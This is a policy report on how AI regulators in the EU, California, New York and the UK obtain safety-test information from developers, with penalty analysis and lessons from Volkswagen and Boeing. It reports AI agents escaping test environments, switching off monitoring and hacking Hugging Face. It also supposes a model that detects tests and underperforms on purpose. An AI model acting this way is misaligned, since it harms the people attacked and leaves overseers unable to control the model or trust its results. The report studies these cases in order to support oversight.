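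Virkkunen treated the requests as a step before an investigation and said the Commission could open investigations later, though some news reports described the requests themselves as an investigation. The Commission also faces the dispute over whether the Act covers models still in testing. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market.

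According to Wilson Sonsini, providers generally have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act. If the AI Office wanted to compare Heron's test results with those of a predecessor from early 2025, the company might argue that the older model's documentation was not yet due.

### What developers must file in California

California's law relies on filing duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive. The subjects include the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks from models it uses internally. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

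That last duty could help an official who suspects a developer of changing its thresholds to suit its results. Suppose Heron's developer raised its threshold for high cyber risk from 20 puzzles to 25. The developer would have to publish the change and explain it, and the official could check whether the change came before or after the test. But the law doesn't require the developer to disclose when it first saw the score.

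The developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a model. Most of the required contents are simple facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can therefore report that outsiders tested Heron without publishing what they wrote.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both deadlines start at discovery, so they don't limit how long a company can take to notice an incident.

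The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers a theft or loss of control that kills or injures somebody, and harm from a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke deception. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, with no known injuries and no damage on the scale of $1 billion, could count only as this kind of deception. A company could plausibly argue that it didn't qualify, and the state might then receive no report.

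The law originally required more of developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the amendments made in response to opponents. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which would have given someone other than the developer access to its records. They narrowed the definitions of some incidents to cover only those that cause actual harm. They also removed the requirement to publicly disclose assessments of internal models.

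The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports, but the law gives it no power to demand the logs behind them. The office may also let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict. A federal rule can qualify even if it doesn't require developers to send reports to California, so the state could end up with less information.

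The register of large developers under New York's RAISE Act will likewise depend on what companies file.

### Subpoenas

A state that wants more information than a developer's filings contain can use the same powers it has over any company. Before California sued OpenAI in November, Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company with an investigative subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence. According to the California Department of Justice, the subpoena covered cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI and its models. It was part of an inquiry that went beyond the attack on Hugging Face.

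The announcement did not name the legal basis. It was probably California's Government Code, which lets the heads of state departments subpoena documents and testimony for their investigations and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. This power is much older than SB 53 and doesn't depend on that law's definitions, so the Attorney General could ask about an incident that injured nobody, or a model that OpenAI never released, if it was relevant to a possible breach of California law.

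Congressional committees and federal agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also have general powers to demand documents. They can use these powers to obtain test logs and company emails, and the emails might show why somebody left a result out.

But a subpoena is a poor substitute for routine supervision. Officials must first open an investigation, usually after something has gone wrong. The company can then challenge the subpoena in court as too broad and dispute each category of document. When California sued OpenAI, the Attorney General's office was still waiting for answers to its detailed questions.

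State powers may also change. The California Department of Justice says that Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. A federal law that overrode SB 53 could end developers' filing duties in California, but its effect on ordinary subpoenas would depend on its wording.

### Testing by agreement

UK AISI relies on agreements with the companies. Testing at CAISI and the review of cyber abilities under US Executive Order 14409 are also voluntary.

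Agreements can still work well, as UK AISI's early access to Anthropic's Mythos showed. The EU, however, sought access for months before Anthropic agreed in June to share the model, according to The Next Web. The AI Office did not yet have its formal powers, so the delay isn't evidence that those powers fail.

Testing by agreement helps more against weak elicitation than against selective reporting. UK AISI produces its own transcripts, so it knows how hard its testers tried and what they found, but it doesn't automatically see the developer's record. If Heron's developer invited UK AISI to test the model but kept its own log private, the institute might find that Heron solved 23 puzzles without learning that the developer had found the same thing two months earlier.

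The Commission can set a deadline and specify the access it wants, while UK AISI has to work on terms the developer agrees to. But the Commission too may prefer to keep a company cooperative.

### Trade secrets, redactions and privilege

Under the EU's rules, developers can keep trade secrets from competitors but not from the regulator. Article 91 has no exception for confidential information, so Heron's developer would have to send it to the Commission. Once the Commission opens formal proceedings, it can require the company to justify its claim of secrecy for each document and supply a redacted version for others to read. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

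In California, the developer redacts its published documents before any state official reads them. It can remove trade secrets and details whose release would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator can therefore see that something is missing and subpoena the full text. These duties don't cover information the developer left out when it wrote the document. If Heron's system card never mentioned the 57.5 per cent score, the company has no redaction to describe, and SB 53 doesn't require it to keep the transcripts.

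Legal privilege can also keep information from regulators. In the United States, a company can usually refuse to hand over confidential communications in which it seeks or receives legal advice. If Heron's developer asked a law firm to assess its test results, officials might never see the assessment. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so sending the test log to a lawyer would not protect it. EU courts apply a narrower privilege in competition cases, protecting advice from independent lawyers but not from a company's own legal staff. The same rule may well apply to requests under the AI Act.

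The EU's implementing regulation also lets a provider request an extension before a deadline expires, and the Commission has to weigh the effect on its investigation. A week's delay matters little if the model has been on sale for a year, but more if the company plans to release it next week.

### Knowing what to ask for

Even under a broad power, the information a regulator receives depends on how it words the request. The table shows what Heron's developer could send in response to four requests if it told the truth but volunteered nothing.

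| Request | A truthful reply |
|---|---|
| Describe Heron's cyber tests | The sentence from the system card |
| Give Heron's score on its first attempt at each puzzle | 35 per cent |
| List every cyber run on any version of Heron, with its date, settings, first-attempt score and best score in ten attempts | The full list, including the 57.5 per cent |
| Give Heron's score after further training on cyber tasks | "We have not tested this" |

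The third request works only if the official knows that Heron had several attempts and that the scoring rule matters. He might learn this from another company's more detailed report, from an outside tester or from an employee. Article 91 requires the Commission to specify what it wants, so it can't demand everything and decide later what it needs. But it can send a second request once the first reply shows what exists, as it did with OpenAI and Anthropic in November.

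No request, however worded, can obtain the score in the last row, because that score doesn't exist. Article 91 covers documents and information, and it does not expressly allow the Commission to order a new experiment. The AI Office would have to use Article 92 to get access to Heron and then train it further itself. A California official has no equivalent power, but he can subpoena the emails in which the testers discussed whether to train Heron further. These might show that they decided not to because they expected the score to rise.

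## What happens when a developer makes a false safety statement?

A false safety statement can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation under California's AI safety law, and up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the European Union. Some laws penalise careless mistakes, while others require proof that somebody lied on purpose. Emails between the developer's testers could be decisive in proving this. No authority appears to have penalised an AI developer yet for what it said about its safety tests.

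### California's ban

The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not make such a statement about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that lied would break the law without risking a fine under it.

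Heron's developer reported that the model solved 35 per cent of the puzzles and stayed below the threshold for high risk. Both claims are true under the scoring rule the developer chose. But the ban also covers misleading statements, and a reader who learned of the 57.5 per cent score might judge the risk differently. The state would also have to show that the puzzles are connected to catastrophic risk, or that the developer misrepresented how it had applied its framework.

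The company could then argue that its statement falls under the ban's exception for statements that are both reasonable and made in good faith. If the team decided before the test to count first attempts, and had a sensible reason, the company would probably be safe. If a manager chose that rule after seeing both scores, emails about the choice could defeat the company's claim of good faith. If the person who wrote the system card sincerely believed that 35 per cent was the only score, but never asked the testers, the statement might be honest but not reasonable.

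The ban is harder to apply to weak elicitation. "Heron solved 35 per cent of the puzzles in our test" is true however little effort the testers made, so a careful lawyer would let the developer publish it. The lawyer would avoid "Heron can solve at most 35 per cent of such puzzles", which is a claim about the model's ability and would be misleading if the testers knew that the score was still rising when they stopped.

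Legislators weakened these rules before they passed the bill. To meet opponents' objections, they added the exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

### Fines in the European Union

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request under Article 91. The maximum is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some commentary gives a maximum of 1 per cent, but that figure comes from Article 99, which covers misleading answers to national authorities and to the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems, not to the Commission.

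The Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A company could therefore face a fine without meaning to hide anything, for example if the AI Office asked for every cyber score and the company's lawyers forgot to check with the cyber team. The rule is well suited to penalizing selective reporting because it covers "incomplete" answers, and the Commission doesn't have to show that the answer misled anyone.

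This rule covers only replies to requests, so it does not cover Heron's system card, which the developer published without being asked. The Commission could still argue that a provider breached the Act's other duties if its technical documentation contained the same misleading claim, and the maximum fine would be the same.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. It must also consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The provider can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

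### Other laws against false statements

Authorities can also use laws that are much older than frontier AI, or in New York's case one that has yet to take effect.

| Law | Statements it covers | What the authority must prove | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Public claims about catastrophic risk or compliance with a safety framework | The statement was materially false or misleading. Reasonable statements in good faith are exempt | $1 million per violation |
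| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Similar claims | Probably much the same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Unfair Competition Law (California) | Claims a company makes in the course of business | The public was likely to be deceived | $2,500 per violation, plus court orders |
| Article 101 (EU) | Answers to the Commission's requests | The answer was incorrect, incomplete or misleading, through intent or negligence | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
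| 18 U.S.C. 1001 (US federal) | Statements in matters within the federal government's jurisdiction | Somebody knowingly and willfully lied about, or concealed, a material fact | Five years in prison, plus fines |

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 covered only statements that a developer knew to be false or misleading. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's, so New York's Attorney General probably won't have to prove intent.

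Consumer-protection law doesn't usually require proof of intent. Florida used this kind of law in June 2026 to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state alleges that the company concealed serious risks from ChatGPT's users and suppressed internal safety warnings, Fortune (2026) reported. The Florida Attorney General also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims too. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence, but it can seek an order and then penalties if the company breaks it.

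The federal false-statements law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, is the only law in the table that carries a prison sentence. It would probably apply if Heron's developer lied to CAISSI, even though CAISSI's tests are voluntary and nobody has to give evidence under oath. But prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a person knew the statement was false. Courts also generally treat silence as criminal concealment only when there is a legal duty to disclose the fact. A developer that volunteers its 35 per cent score to CAISSI and withholds the other may therefore be safe from prosecution. The law does not cover false statements to Californian or European officials.

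The United Kingdom has no equivalent rule for AI developers, and UK AISI can't penalise a company that gives it false information. The country's competition authority can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, but consumers would not see a confidential briefing to UK AISI.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as having "high" cyber ability under its safety framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had broken the law by not following the framework.

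The dispute was about a clause in OpenAI's framework that calls for extra safeguards for models with high cyber ability, to protect against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from its own tests and its experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, so it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

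California does not appear to have taken any public action over the allegation, and no court has decided which reading is right.

SB 53 treats failing to follow a framework and falsely claiming to follow it as separate violations. The good-faith exemption covers only statements. If OpenAI sincerely misread its own clause, it might have a defence against the charge of making a misleading statement, but that defence would not cover releasing the model without the required safeguards.

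The developer also writes the clause and can benefit from its ambiguity. OpenAI could have added the condition about autonomy to its framework before the release, and SB 53 would have required it to publish a justification that the public could judge. If courts accept an ambiguous clause as an excuse, developers will have less reason to write clear ones.

Even on OpenAI's reading, its compliance depended on its own autonomy tests. If those tests were too weak, GPT-5.3-Codex might have needed the safeguards. An official would need the test records to check this, and SB 53 doesn't require OpenAI to file them.

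### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over a series of cyberattacks by the company's agents, including the attack on Hugging Face. It was the first lawsuit by a state over these attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

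The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests its models. OpenAI allegedly said that it monitored its models robustly, that its test environments were secure enough to stop models from breaking out and doing damage, and that it kept its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI instead broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the company missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped.

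Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta points to the company's report in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. He also cites OpenAI research published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

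A court may find some of OpenAI's assurances easier to test than others. Companies can usually defend vague praise, such as "robust", by arguing that no reasonable person would take it literally. "Constant oversight" is more specific, though the two sides could still disagree about what counts as oversight. A customer might have assumed that people were watching, but METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, as Johnson (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

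The state also accuses OpenAI of thwarting its investigation. Bonta served a subpoena on the company at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI has since handed over only "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. It says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

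OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times. The company also says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). The state disagrees and points to the Australian portal that an agent accessed in June. OpenAI's spokesman said the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

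The accounts of the investigation are partly compatible, since OpenAI could have given several briefings and still produced very few documents. The lawsuit came about seven weeks after the September subpoena, which is a short time for a company to search its emails and remove privileged material. But OpenAI had already counted more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, so it should have been able to produce a list of them quickly. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

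### Why the state did not lead with SB 53

The lawsuit has two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The cover of the complaint lists the laws on which the state bases the case, and SB 53 is not among them. The state could still argue that a breach of SB 53 violated the Unfair Competition Law, which covers "unlawful" business practices as well as misleading ones.

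The older Unfair Competition Law has several advantages for the state. It isn't limited to statements about catastrophic risk, so Bonta doesn't have to show that OpenAI's assurances concerned harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also has no exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. SB 53 provides only for a fine, while under the older law a court can also order a company to change its practices and return money to customers.

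The fines are small. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so it would have to prove 200 violations by each of the two named defendants to reach $1 million, the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. Court orders matter more than the fines. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to improve its monitoring of agents. He added that discovery, when each side has to show the other its evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. The public may never see that account if the parties settle before trial.

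### Would a fine outweigh a week's delay?

Suppose Heron's developer has a turnover of $40 billion a year and expects Heron to bring in $4 billion of that, or about $77 million a week. An honest system card would put Heron above the threshold for high risk, so the company would have to delay the launch by a week to add safeguards and would lose about $77 million in sales.

A company that cared only about money would compare this sum with the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The table shows how high that chance must be for honesty to cost less.

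| Penalty | Amount | Chance needed to outweigh one week's delay | Chance needed to outweigh four weeks' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | Never enough | Never enough |
| One violation under the earlier bill | $10 million | Never enough | Never enough |
| 100 violations of SB 53 | $100 million | 77% | Never enough |
| EU fine at a quarter of the maximum | $300 million | 26% | Never enough |
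| EU fine at the maximum | $1.2 billion | 6% | 26% |

A $1 million fine can't outweigh $77 million, even if the company is certain to pay it. The original $10 million wouldn't have been enough either, so the cut made little difference to the incentive to lie for a company this large. The cut matters more for a smaller developer. If a company with a turnover of $500 million also expected a tenth of its turnover to come from its new model, a week's delay would cost just under $1 million, about the same as the fine.

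The European maximum fine rises with a developer's turnover, so the chance needed stays at about 6 per cent, except for the smallest developers, for which €15 million may be more than 3 per cent of turnover. But the Commission calculates the maximum from the previous year's turnover. If Heron's developer had doubled its turnover in a year, the maximum would be $600 million and the chance needed would rise to 13 per cent.

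Even a 6 per cent chance of a large fine may be hard to achieve, because the Commission has to suspect a false answer, prove it and then choose a large fine. If it notices one false answer in five and can prove half of those, the chance of a fine is 10 per cent. At the maximum fine, the expected fine is $120 million, which is more than the delay would cost. If it can prove only a quarter of those it notices, the chance falls to 5 per cent and the expected fine to $60 million, so lying is again more profitable than accepting the delay. The checks for selective reporting and weak elicitation therefore affect deterrence as much as the size of the fine does.

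The $77 million is also only a rough estimate of the delay's cost. It measures sales, but the company would save some computing costs during the delay and might make some of the sales later. On the other hand, a rival could release its own model that week and win customers for years.

### Penalties beyond a single fine

The state could allege several violations on the same facts. If Heron's system card was misleading, the Attorney General might also argue that the company had failed to publish a proper summary of its results and to follow its framework. Those three violations would carry a maximum total penalty of $3 million. The company might also have repeated the claim in blog posts and interviews, but SB 53 doesn't specify how to count repetitions. The state would need 77 violations at the maximum penalty to match one week's sales.

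The number of violations can be much higher under the Unfair Competition Law, because courts have some freedom to decide what counts as one. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. If two defendants were each penalized $2,500 per violation, 15,400 violations would add up to $77 million. A court could reach that number if it counted every customer who received a misleading statement, but not if it counted each blog post once.

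An order that kept Heron off the market for three months would cost its developer about $1 billion, so an 8 per cent chance of such an order would outweigh a week's sales. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model under the AI Act, but only for reasons connected with compliance or risk, not simply to punish a false answer.

California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. This remedy is a weak deterrent by itself. If Heron's developer has a 50 per cent chance of losing the week's profits and faces no other penalty, it would still keep half of them on average by lying.

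Damage to a company's reputation may cost it more than any of these fines. If customers cut their spending by 1 per cent for a year after learning of the false statement, the company would lose $400 million. A 20 per cent chance of exposure would then be enough to make honesty the cheaper choice. This estimate is the least certain, because many customers may not care how a developer scored its cyber puzzles. Business customers who rely on the system card to manage their own risks would have more reason to leave.

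Penalties for individuals can deter false statements even when the company could easily afford a fine. A manager who signs a false statement to a federal agency risks prison, a penalty the company can't take on for him. Few managers would accept even a small risk of prison to launch a week earlier. But California's and the EU's AI laws impose the penalties for false safety statements on companies, so a manager who signs one answers mainly to his employer.

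### Do penalties teach companies to say less?

A developer can avoid making a false safety statement by making no statement. Critics of SB 53's ban on false statements have objected that it turns every sentence about catastrophic risk into a legal liability, so companies will discuss the risk less. Heron's developer, for example, might respond to the threat of a fine by deleting the sentence about the cyber puzzles, which would leave the public knowing even less about Heron.

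But developers are no longer free to withhold this information. A large developer in California faces the same maximum fine for failing to publish the required framework and summaries as for making a misleading statement. In the EU, a provider that ignores a request for information risks the same maximum fine as one that gives a false answer. The table shows how these rules affect four choices open to Heron's developer if the AI Office has asked for every cyber score.

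| What the developer discloses | In its Californian system card | In its reply to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Lawful | Complete |
| Only the 35 per cent score | Possibly misleading | Incomplete, so it risks a fine |
| That it tested Heron's cyber ability, with no score | Possibly too brief to count as a summary of results | Incomplete, so it risks a fine |
| Nothing | A breach of the duty to publish, if the test was part of its risk assessment | A failure to answer, so it risks a fine |

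The reply is convincing for the EU, where an official can specify exactly what a developer's answer should contain. California's law requires summaries but doesn't specify how detailed they must be, so a developer can still disclose less, and a short system card may be its safest option.

Neither law prevents a company from cutting back on voluntary disclosures, such as research papers, interviews and detailed accounts of incidents. The good-faith exemption should protect a researcher whose honest and reasonable opinion turns out to be wrong. It is less reassuring to a company that fears a lawsuit under another law. California used OpenAI's disclosures about monitoring, and the incident count the company gave the Attorney General's office, in its case against OpenAI. Another developer might conclude that it is better not to count such incidents.

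There is little evidence yet that companies have started saying less. On 16 September, after California had announced its investigation, OpenAI published a new policy for disclosing incidents and promised to favour openness "even when significance is uncertain". Reuters reported that OpenAI and other companies had often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after outside researchers had found them. Fear of penalties could explain the delays, but so could embarrassment and the time needed to investigate.

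Regulators could reduce the incentive to stay quiet by treating a company more leniently if it promptly corrects its own mistake. They could also specify the facts a summary must include, such as the number of runs and the scoring rule, so that a company could not protect itself by omitting them. Both measures would work better than only raising the fine for false statements, because a higher fine would give companies even more reason to keep their summaries brief.

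In the United States, the answer also depends on whether the government can force companies to disclose anything. xAI has challenged another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech, and that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets. Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, thinks other developers could use similar arguments against future transparency laws, though OpenAI and Anthropic have not sued and have published the summaries. The case is before an appeals court, and *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide from the AI policy group CAIDP, said an opinion was expected later in 2026.

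A ruling for xAI would not automatically affect SB 53, which requires different information for a different purpose. But if courts struck down SB 53's required summaries, the ban on false statements might well survive, because the First Amendment gives little protection to fraud. Californian developers could then lawfully say nothing about their tests but still be fined for misleading statements, which is what critics of the ban fear.

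## What have regulators in other industries learned from relying on company data?

Regulators of medicines, cars, aircraft and factories relied on company data long before frontier AI existed. In four well-documented cases, the results that reached the regulator or the public looked acceptable, and the fault came to light only through another source. In three of them, researchers found the fault in a government archive, on public roads or by repeating measurements. In the fourth, Boeing's 737 MAX, it came to light only after two aircraft had crashed.

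### Antidepressant trials

A company must test a new medicine on patients and send the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it in the United States. The company also needs the FDA's permission to start the trials, so the agency knows which results to expect. Doctors mostly learn about these trials from medical journals.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the published literature. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

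| The FDA's view of the trial | Published with that result | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 trials in published papers, 48 (94 per cent) looked positive. In the FDA's files, 38 of the 74 trials (51 per cent) were positive. The published papers made the drugs look 32 per cent more effective overall than the full set did, and 69 per cent more effective for the drug with the largest gap. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held papers back or journals had turned them down.

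The FDA had all the trials, so the harm fell on doctors and their patients. An official in Sacramento who reads Heron's system card is in the same position as those doctors. The AI Office could put itself in the FDA's position by demanding every run, but the FDA also knows about each trial before anyone knows its result. A regulator would have the same advantage if AI developers filed their test plans in advance.

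### Missing results in the trial register

US law now also requires companies and researchers to post the results of most trials in a public database within a year of completion. In spring 2026 the FDA found that 29.6 per cent of the trials probably covered by this duty had no posted results, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. The agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. Some of those trials had public funding, so commercial interest can't explain every missing result.

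The FDA had rarely done more than remind sponsors to report their trial results. Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies* reported in April that the agency had sent 232 preliminary warnings over 13 years and just eight formal notices of non-compliance since 2021. It could seek fines of up to $10,000 a day but had not collected any. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on penalties explains that the agency considers any corrections a company makes after a notice, so even a late filer may avoid a fine.

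The few formal notices seem to have worked. Acceleron Pharma added trial results for an abandoned cancer drug to the database after the FDA threatened in 2021 to fine it. Ocugen reported a failed trial of an eye drug within the 30 days the FDA allowed.

The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines asked the FDA to send at least 250 preliminary warnings a year, more than it sent in all of those 13 years, and to fine anyone who ignored a formal notice (FDA's reply, 2024). The agency agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused to impose the fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. In October 2026 it sent formal notices to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

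Compliance is no better in Europe. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) cites a study that found half of all medicine trials in Europe were breaching a new transparency law. The European Medicines Agency announced new measures in July, after 20 health groups urged it to act.

The register did at least let the FDA count the gaps and calculate its 29.6 per cent figure, because trials had entries in the database before they had results. Nobody can calculate an equivalent figure for tests of dangerous AI abilities, because no regulator has a list of the tests that developers started. But an AI regulator that sets up a register will also need staff to chase missing entries, or many developers may ignore it, as drug companies have.

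### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved new car models based largely on manufacturers' own laboratory tests, some of which it repeated. In these tests, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The EPA published the procedure in detail so that every manufacturer would measure the same thing.

From this, Volkswagen's engineers also knew exactly what a test looked like. According to the EPA's notice of violation from September 2015, the company's software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, barometric pressure and how long the engine had been running. During a test on rollers, for example, the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays almost still. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. On the road, it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount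 of nitrogen oxides.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, paid West Virginia University well under $100,000 to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on American roads with portable equipment. The university reported in May 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars had passed tests in the Californian regulator's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road.

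For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, on top of a settlement of up to $14.7 billion, mostly for buying back or repairing cars.

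An official who reran Heron's 40 puzzles with the developer's own harness would be doing what the regulators' laboratories did. The rerun would show whether the developer reported the score correctly, but if Heron recognises the puzzles and deliberately underperforms, it could do so again. The EPA concluded that repeating the known tests on cars was not enough. Within a week of its notice, it told manufacturers that it would also test cars under conditions typical of normal driving, and it declined to describe the new tests. The European Union has required road tests for new models since 2017.

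The comparison has limits. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected the test, so investigators could look for the code and the people responsible. A language model may learn to detect tests without anyone intending it. The university's researchers also had an agreed unit, grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, that applied equally on a motorway and in a laboratory. Nobody has an equivalent unit for hacking ability, or an obvious way to measure it in ordinary use. The researchers could also rent a car without asking Volkswagen, whereas outsiders have to ask Heron's developer for access to the model without its safeguards.

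### Boeing's 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work, so some Boeing engineers approved parts of Boeing's designs on the government's behalf. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

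The fault was in flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move a control surface on the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. A single faulty sensor could activate MCAS.

Parts of the FAA did not know about the extension of MCAS. According to Boeing's 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, two of the company's technical pilots deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. That group's final report omitted MCAS, as did airlines' manuals. Other Boeing employees had told a different part of the FAA about the extension, but the group that needed the information did not have it. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud.

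Investigators for the US House transportation committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator. He judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, and the company did not share the test result with the FAA.

MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. Boeing's $2.5 billion settlement was mostly compensation for airlines and included a criminal penalty of $243.6 million.

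In December 2020 Congress required aircraft manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. It also gave the FAA a say over which company employees may act on its behalf and set penalties for managers who pressure them. Congress still let these employees do certification work for the FAA, because the agency doesn't have enough engineers to do it all. The FAA had by then taken back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. In late September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue these certificates again, in alternating weeks with the FAA, so the agency can compare its findings with Boeing's.

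AI developers have even more freedom than Boeing had, because they choose their testers and usually their tests. MCAS changed after Boeing first described it, much as Heron did after its cyber test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit of an AI company can become misleading "within days or weeks". They propose that each finding list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one changes. For Heron, one condition could be that it receives no further training.

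The main difference is time. Boeing took more than five years to develop the 737 MAX, and the FAA had many opportunities to ask what had changed, while a developer may update an AI model every month. The FAA could also withhold certification, and it had long-established categories for how dangerous a failure would be. AI regulators have no agreed scale of danger, and the jurisdictions covered here have no general system for approving models before release.

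### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories in highly polluting industries had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and send a report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, but factories reported paying about $480 on average, which suggests that some auditors did not take all the measurements.

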